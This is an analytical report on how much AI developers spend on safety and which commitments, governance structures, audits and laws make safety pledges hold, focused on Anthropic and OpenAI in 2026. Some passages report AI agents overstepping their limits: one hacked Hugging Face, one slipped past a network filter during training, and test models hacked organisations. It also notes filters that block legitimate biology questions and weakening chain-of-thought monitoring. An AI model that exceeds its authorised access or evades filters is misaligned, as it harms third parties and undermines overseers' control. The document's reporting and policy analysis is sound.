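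Two developers could report different safety spending without either being dishonest, because one may count RLHF, which serves both safety and sales, and the other may not. Counting it adds a lot of work that the company would have paid for anyway, but leaving out everything with commercial value omits measures that prevent harm. Spending reports would be more useful if they separated safety work that has commercial value from research that no customer would pay for.

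A percentage also doesn't show how much compute a company uses for safety research. A company that uses 3 per cent of its 1,000 units for safety uses 30, while one that uses 20 per cent of its 100 units uses only 20. The first company may be able to run experiments that the second can't, even though the second gives up a larger share of the compute it could use for other work.

Tracking one company over time would avoid some of these problems, if its definitions stayed the same. Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish similar measurements, but acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's own work carries risks. A developer under pressure to raise its share could relabel existing projects as safety research, so an auditor would need to see the list of projects as well as the total.

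### How much should they spend?

In the journal Science in 2024, AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The figure is a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation of how much safety research is worth.

Anthropic's 6 per cent is far below a third, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 6 per cent covers only compute, while a research budget also pays for staff. The third also includes ethical use, which is a broader category than alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Suppose a company has a research budget of $7 billion for compute and $3 billion for staff. If it spends 6 per cent of the compute budget and 20 per cent of the staff budget on safety, the total is $1.02 billion, or about 10 per cent.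 To reach a third without using more compute for safety, it would have to spend 97 per cent of its staff budget on safety. In practice, it would have to move a lot of compute as well as staff.

In 2025 the economist Charles Jones asked how much it would be worth to society to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He started with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4 per cent of a year's GDP, through lost economic activity, in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 per cent of the population. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that large, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be justified.

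He also used economists' estimates of the value of reducing the risk of death, which are based on choices such as how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. In the United States, this value is around $10 million per life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5 per cent of GDP a year.

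This simple calculation assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones's fuller model also accounts for how effective the spending would be, and he concludes that at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified even if we place no value on future generations. The best amount can range from zero, if the risk is tiny or money can't reduce it, to many times 1 per cent, if the risk is high and the spending works well.

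One per cent of US GDP is about $860 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending that much for a year is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.009 percentage points. Nobody has shown how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk from AI, though people who think that risk is serious may expect research to meet this threshold easily. The $10 million figure is based on small workplace risks and may not apply to the death of everyone at once. The fact that a country spent 4 per cent of GDP on a pandemic also doesn't prove that the spending was justified.

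Jones's estimate is for society as a whole, so we can't use it to work out what share of its budget a particular developer should spend. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. It would take 90 developers, each spending a third of a $10 billion research budget on safety, to reach that total. Much of the cost might instead come from slower progress, as it came from people staying at home during the pandemic. If a developer postponed a useful model to make it safer, society would go without the model's benefits in the meantime, and that loss wouldn't appear in anyone's safety budget.

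## What have developers done when safety cost them revenue?

Outsiders can often see when a company turns away a customer or holds back a finished model, but they can't easily check its research budget. In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its warnings. Mowshowitz sets out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi. Amodei and Calvin each chose items that suited their own case, so neither list shows how the company usually behaves.

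### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. For example, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need strong protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

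Anthropic's pledge to pause training under certain conditions would have cost it money only if those conditions arose, and the company never announced a pause under the pledge. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

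Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone, and that a promise binding only Anthropic no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. This is also the argument for staying at the frontier. Anthropic had made the promise when it had much less revenue to lose. The change leaves room for a pause mainly when Anthropic is well ahead, which is also when a pause would cost it least. That may seldom happen, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

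Some supporters of these policies had always expected revisions. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, compared companies' early commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases to learn from. He argued that waiting for rigorous research could take decades, and that critics should look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he had a personal interest in the subject.

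His argument supports revisions that reflect better knowledge of the risks. It gives less support to removing a limit because competitors haven't adopted it, since that inaction was foreseeable in 2023. Calvin listed both the removal and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that he said contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi.

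Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers, had seen a draft of version 3.0. He told Time that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarms people. Fixed thresholds also let outsiders show that a company has broken its word. This is hard to do if the company promised only to weigh the risks and publish its reasoning, because it can do both and still continue development.

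### Holding back Mythos

Amodei says Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge, but chose not to make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a limited group of partners could use them, to find and repair weaknesses in their own defences.

Amodei thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The February date comes from Anthropic, but the gap between the announcement in April and the general release in June was public. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a programmer. The restriction also gained only limited time, since Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched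 Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait. Anthropic was short of computing power that spring, and it released Mythos-class models to everyone only after renting the Colossus 1 data centre. A company without enough servers for its existing customers would have struggled to offer them a larger model, so Anthropic may have lost less revenue by waiting than one might assume from the dates.

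Anthropic's filters on biological questions are a clearer case of a continuing cost. Amodei says the company blocks many legitimate questions because it wants to catch nearly every attempt to make a weapon. Months of work on the filters hadn't solved this problem. He says biologists joke about the filters and competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Anthropic has kept the filters even though they drive away customers whom Amodei, who trained as a biologist, particularly wants.

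### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Until September 2025, Chinese companies could buy Anthropic's services through subsidiaries elsewhere, even though Anthropic refused to sell in China. Anthropic then barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. It wanted to keep Claude from helping China's military and intelligence services.

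In February 2026 Amodei put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Nobody outside the company has confirmed his estimate. Anthropic had said it was earning more than $5 billion a year when it imposed the ban, so a loss of $300 million a year would have been about 6 per cent of revenue. The rule is public, and Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic was still, as far as he knew, the only frontier developer with one.

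Anthropic's ban, which rivals haven't matched after a year, is better evidence of conviction than a public statement. It could also serve Anthropic's interests by making it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers, though Amodei says this practice, called distillation, is generally not a major commercial threat. The ban's safety benefit is less certain, because a Chinese firm that loses access to Claude can use a Chinese model instead.

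### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to concede. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

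The department had issued its designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The judges delayed the effect of their ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

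The two rulings are compatible. The California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. The appeals court did not dispute that conclusion and had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But it held that the law it was applying depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear further restrictions on work the Pentagon considered essential.

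Other developers also train their models to refuse some tasks. If the ruling stands, any developer that insists on a limit the military dislikes could face the same label, even if its reasons are sincere. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Consumers and businesses responded differently. Claude's app rose to first place in Apple's US App Store within days of the designation. But in court documents filed in March, Anthropic said that more than 100 corporate customers had expressed concern, and its finance chief warned that the company could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. Because Anthropic was suing over the loss, it had good reason to describe the loss as large.

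Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so any such loss was small beside its growth. The $200 million contract was smaller still, equal to about 26 hours of revenue at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The designation threatened far more than the contract, because many large companies also work for the Pentagon and might have stopped using Claude altogether to avoid trouble. In October, Anthropic's prospectus still listed the Pentagon among its risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

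This refusal stands out because the government was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits and a competitor was ready to take the business. Anthropic may have expected some public sympathy, but it could hardly have counted on enough to offset the risk. Amodei wrote in October that the company's stance "could have seriously damaged" its future.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's largest interruptions followed an accident. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion into its data systems. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own AI had carried out the attack, using stolen login details and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

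On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September, six days after restarting that run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just classified as its first model with "Critical" cyberattack abilities.

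The second interruption went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, but in both accounts the company was responding to something that had already gone wrong.

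OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns and the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old. The public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks but was otherwise the company's best product. Shelving the newer model cost OpenAI the extra revenue from an upgrade, which is much less than the revenue from its leading product.

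An unreliable agent would also have been a poor product, and OpenAI had already seen what an agent could do to another company. Shelving the model protected OpenAI and its customers as well as third parties, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if only third parties were at risk.

Outsiders can confirm more about the accident than about the pauses. Hugging Face found the intrusion, and METR and Redwood Research published reports on the agents' behaviour. For the pauses, OpenAI alone decided which models counted among its most capable and when its safeguards were good enough.

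### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not a response to a single accident.

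Anthropic wanted to use the delay to protect the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve alignment, partly by correcting the training data and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. It also wanted to check, before adopting any major new training method, whether people could still monitor the resulting model. Mathur said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

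*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei describing two other delays. He said Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, which pushed back some launches. It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Unlike the six-week delay, which applied to a model Anthropic hadn't begun to train, these delays affected models that already existed.

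The fourth measure is the experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new leading model to develop more capable ones. Safety and security work is exempt. If Anthropic trained a new leading model every four months, the wait would cover about 12 per cent of the time between models. Researchers could still use older models during the wait, so their work would slow by less than 12 per cent. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would cover half to three quarters of the four months.

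Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company would lose revenue later, unless it made up the time in later stages of training. For example, if the new model would have added $1 billion a month to sales, releasing it six weeks late would lose about $1.4 billion, minus whatever the freed computing power earned in the meantime.

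Investors didn't treat the announcement as bad news, though the rise in the share price that day had several possible causes. Part of it was already public. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October a decision to delay the pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month". Anthropic listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

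The earlier disclosure supports Anthropic's account in two ways. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. Anthropic also made the decision before the listing, when a warning about slower progress might have reduced the price investors would pay. But nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone will judge when its security is good enough to begin. Tech Trenches makes the same objection to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work.

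### New models and faster research

Anthropic kept releasing powerful models after Amodei's first essay called for slower progress. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to slow their work but not stop it, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

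Anthropic would have finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before the essay appeared, so releasing it in September doesn't prove that the company had ignored its own advice. The November releases are harder to reconcile with a hold on new frontier models. They may have been modest updates that the existing filters could handle, or Anthropic may have imposed the hold afterwards. The passage that Johnson quotes doesn't name any of the postponed models, so outsiders can't estimate the lost sales.

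METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October, at the company's invitation. It estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative before publication, according to Tech Trenches.

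If Anthropic progresses at twice its 2025 speed but loses six of the year's 52 weeks completely to the delay, it would still make as much progress that year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its 2025 speed. At the low end of METR's range, the equivalent is 60 weeks. The real loss would be smaller than six weeks, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits. The delay therefore makes Anthropic slower than it would be without the delay, but probably not slower than it was in 2025.

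Google apparently didn't delay its models in a comparable way. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. Google said the last one, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Amodei wants to slow that process, so on this point the race to the top hadn't yet changed the behavior of one of Anthropic's strongest rivals.

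### Which decisions came before an accident?

Anthropic made the 2023 pledge, banned Chinese-owned customers, refused the Pentagon and held back Mythos without a public accident forcing it to. OpenAI paused training twice, both times after incidents, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after two months of bad publicity and failed internal tests. This difference favours Anthropic, though much of the evidence comes from a list its chief executive wrote to defend the company. Mowshowitz accepts on thezvi that the listed decisions were expensive, but suspects that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act in ways the public couldn't see.

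The November measures are harder to classify, because Anthropic had reasons to slow down that it would not have had a year earlier. Amodei says nothing had gone wrong, which may be true of the particular model, but Anthropic had admitted on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. By late November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Voters had also just elected a Democratic majority to the House of Representatives after a campaign marked by hostility to AI, and its leader had promised to make regulation a priority.

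Developers don't always slow down after accidents and publicity. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. It began a series of Gemini 4 releases about a month later.

Anthropic has kept its costly rules about whom it serves and what they may do with Claude, but it gave up the one promise that could have stopped it from training more powerful models while its rivals continued. The November delay partly revives that idea, but it lasts six weeks and Anthropic can change its terms. Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative if the safety work is unfinished and a rival has just released a better model.

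## What makes a safety commitment hold?

Anthropic gave up nothing when it pledged in 2023 to pause and, as far as outsiders can tell, lost little when it withdrew the pledge in 2026. Once keeping a promise starts to hurt a developer, it will probably do so only if breaking the promise would hurt more. Customers, directors, rivals and courts can all penalize a developer for breaking a promise, though some have much more power to do so than others.

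### Promises that are expensive to break

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals from international relations to AI. A costly signal is a statement or action that the sender can't back down from without losing political standing, reputation or money. A developer that doesn't intend to keep its word has less reason to send such a signal, so others have more reason to believe the signal. The report describes four kinds of cost.

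| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | A large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back | Work on models that people can interpret more easily |

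Some of these costs do little to bind a developer later. Once a company has built a testing facility, the money is gone whether or not it uses the facility on its next model. A company can also stop paying instalments, and outsiders may not notice. If a company ties its hands with a promise, it faces a penalty for breaking it only if somebody cares enough to impose one. Anthropic tied its hands with the pause pledge, yet its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it withdrew the pledge.

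Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also discuss Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. They class the cost of waiting as an instalment cost because Anthropic couldn't offset it later. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor's restraint.

A company usually has to disclose information to make its signal credible, and CSET warns that this openness can conflict with privacy and security. For example, a developer could prove that it guards its models well by publishing its defences, but the details could also help thieves steal the models.

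### How well did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They answered each question for each company using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

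The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret defences would score the same as one with none. Some signatories also mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores therefore measure how much companies disclosed better than how safely they behaved.

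Even a high score doesn't show that the promise made a difference, because the company might have done the same work anyway. The first seven companies also worded their promises to cover only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never trained such a model had to do very little. The White House set up no system to monitor whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they have done to meet each commitment.

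### Who can overrule whom?

A company can also give power over its decisions to people who gain less from breaking its promises. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter, so they may turn down profit for the sake of safety. But the law doesn't set the weight of each interest. If directors are informed and have no personal stake, courts generally accept the balance they choose unless no sensible person would approve of it.

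Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so someone harmed by a careless release can't sue on this ground. Shareholders need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Two per cent of Anthropic was worth roughly $28 billion at the closing price on 30 November, so the $2 million threshold that came with listing made such a lawsuit possible for many more investors. Anthropic says that the legal form permits directors to consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them the right incentives.

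To deal with this, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees who can elect a majority of its board. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no shares in the company, receive none of its profits and are independent of its management and investors.

The founders have a separate source of power. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes however many shares public investors buy. This arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

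Employees have special shares that let them vote on certain matters, and their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

If every public shareholder wanted to remove the directors for delaying a model, the founders could outvote them, so the structure can prevent an investor revolt against safety. If the founders wanted to release a dangerous model, the trustees could elect directors who would refuse. But the founders could then try to win over the employees, whose votes might decide the matter. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen in such a dispute.

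The structure does not protect against a mistake that founders, employees and trustees all make. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anthropic is also bound by its contracts, regardless of who holds the voting rights. It has promised to pay for roughly $500 billion of computing, some of it over ten years, even if it doesn't use the capacity. If the board withdrew a profitable model for safety reasons, the company would still have to pay.

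At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. It held about 26 per cent of the shares after a restructuring in October 2025, so its control doesn't depend on owning a majority. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general oversee the foundation, so they can intervene too, as can shareholders.

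These terms could stop investors from forcing through a release that the committee opposed. They are less likely to stop a release that OpenAI's leaders favour, because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the terms took effect. Formal control failed after the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, because almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board hadn't given safety as its reason, but the episode shows that directors may be unable to use their legal powers if the staff threaten to leave.

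### Two firms that could slow down

Controlling one company doesn't solve the problem of rivals. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down for safety work or proceed at full speed. The numbers show how much each developer values the result, including its own protection from a disaster, with A's number first.

| | B slows | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
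| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by proceeding. A therefore does better by proceeding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both proceed and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This is a simpler version of the race models described earlier.

Suppose A commits to slow if B slows and to proceed if B proceeds. If B can rely on this, it can no longer get 4 by proceeding while A slows. B gets 3 if both slow and 2 if both proceed, so it slows. Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

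Verification matters because A may have to slow before it can tell whether B has kept the deal. Let p be the chance that B complies. If A slows, it gets 3 if B complies and 0 if B cheats, an average of 3p. If A refuses the deal, both firms proceed and A gets 2. Slowing is therefore better for A only if 3p is greater than 2, so B must be more than two-thirds likely to comply. If B is only 60 per cent likely to comply, slowing gives A an average of 1.8, and A should refuse.

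This assumes that B won't slow unless A does. If A could cheat in secret while B slowed, A would get 4, so each firm needs a way to check that the other has slowed.

### Outside evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide such a check. In Amodei's plan, they would have a desk, an entry badge and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could speak directly to employees and publish their conclusions without company editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad. Amodei calls this arrangement the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

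Suppose evaluators catch half of all cheating early enough for A to resume at full speed and get 2 instead of 0. A then averages 1 when B cheats, and needs to be only 50 per cent confident that B will comply. If evaluators caught 90 per cent of cheating, A would need to be only 17 per cent confident. Evaluators can therefore make an agreement possible between companies that don't much trust each other.

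Evaluators have to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns an average of $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason not to offend it. The article also questions METR's independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic.

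Even independent evaluators need enough access to detect violations. If companies keep withholding some of the access they promised, evaluators will catch less cheating, and each company will have to trust its rivals more before it slows down.

### A shared limit on capability

Developers would also have to agree on what counts as slowing down. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that they keep their models' capability within common limits until they reach an agreed milestone in monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, which he says is becoming less reliable.

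He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln qᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct one. Better predictions give a lower L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40 per cent would have an L of 0.92, and one that gave each of them 50 per cent would have an L of 0.69.

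GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI began to get solutions to open mathematics problems with a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what they would be and isn't proposing this range as the limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026) reports that he gave neither a first limit nor a starting date.

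OpenAI can't directly compare its score with a rival's, because developers use different test data, and OpenAI's is code from inside the company. A common limit would need a common test, probably one that a neutral body kept secret so that nobody could train on it. Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A firm could therefore stay within a limit based only on perplexity and still pull ahead of its rivals, so he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

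OpenAI published its own scores even though, in Pachocki's words, this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI can't take that information back, but publishing it doesn't commit the company to stop at any particular score. Altman and Brockman later argued that common standards would keep developers that put safety first from losing out to their competitors, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. In the two-firm example, such standards would remove the risk of getting 0.

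### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Competition law may forbid the agreement the two firms need. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal whatever their purpose, such as those to fix prices or simply to restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output. If a court put the pact in the first group, a safety justification probably wouldn't make it legal.

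The law firm suggests that companies would be safer if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable. But this leaves out the part of the deal that matters in the example, which is that each company slows down only because the other does.

Courts might be suspicious of the agreement in the example because two firms that agreed to raise their prices could face exactly the same payoffs. Each would gain from the agreement but be tempted to cheat. The payoffs don't show whether the firms gain by avoiding a disaster or by making customers wait longer for better products.

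Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver of competition law so that developers can discuss some of these limits. Felstead (2025) had earlier argued, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of an investigation could deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Felstead also argued that US policy could allow such cooperation without abandoning the main principles of competition law.

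Soon after Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs are seeking three times their damages and a court order against the companies. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their case relies almost entirely on public statements, including executives' remarks about needing a waiver. Executives who make public promises to bind themselves may therefore also be creating evidence that can be used against them.

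Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. An American waiver might also not be enough for companies that sell worldwide. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that nobody in Europe could grant one.

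### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

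The outside auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, which nobody monitored. An auditor could report whether a company has kept its security promises without publishing details that would help thieves. But a company that fails its audit faces no legal penalty under the accord, so the auditor's findings matter only if customers, investors or staff act on them.

An agreement between several companies also requires more trust than one between two. Five of the signatories compete to develop leading models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. Suppose each developer thinks each of its four rivals is 90 per cent likely to comply, independently of the others. The chance that all four comply is then about 66 per cent. If a single cheat would do as much damage as in the two-firm example, that is just short of the two-thirds needed.

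According to Mathur, Amodei similarly argued in November that voluntary commitments aren't enough because one company's failure could put the public at risk even if most others followed safety standards.

### Laws that bind every rival

A law can change the payoffs. Suppose a government imposes a fine of 2.5 on any firm that proceeds. A firm that proceeds while its rival slows now gets 1.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by slowing too. If both proceed, each gets −0.5, which is less than the 0 it would get by slowing alone. Whatever its rival does, each firm now does better by slowing, so neither has to trust the other. A fine of 1.5 would be too small, because a firm that expected its rival to proceed would still prefer to proceed.

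No law in force sets a general speed limit of this kind. Liability makes a developer pay after its product causes harm. In the United States, an injured person usually has to show that the company was careless or that its product was defective. A revised European Union directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

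The American security think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that legislators decide in advance who is liable for AI accidents, instead of leaving it to courts case by case. Developers could then consider the cost of accidents when deciding how carefully to build a model. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, says that liability alone won't ensure safety. He is right at least about the largest disasters, because no developer could pay for the damage.

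The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion in annual revenue, about what Anthropic earned in the 12 months to September, the maximum would be just over $1 billion.

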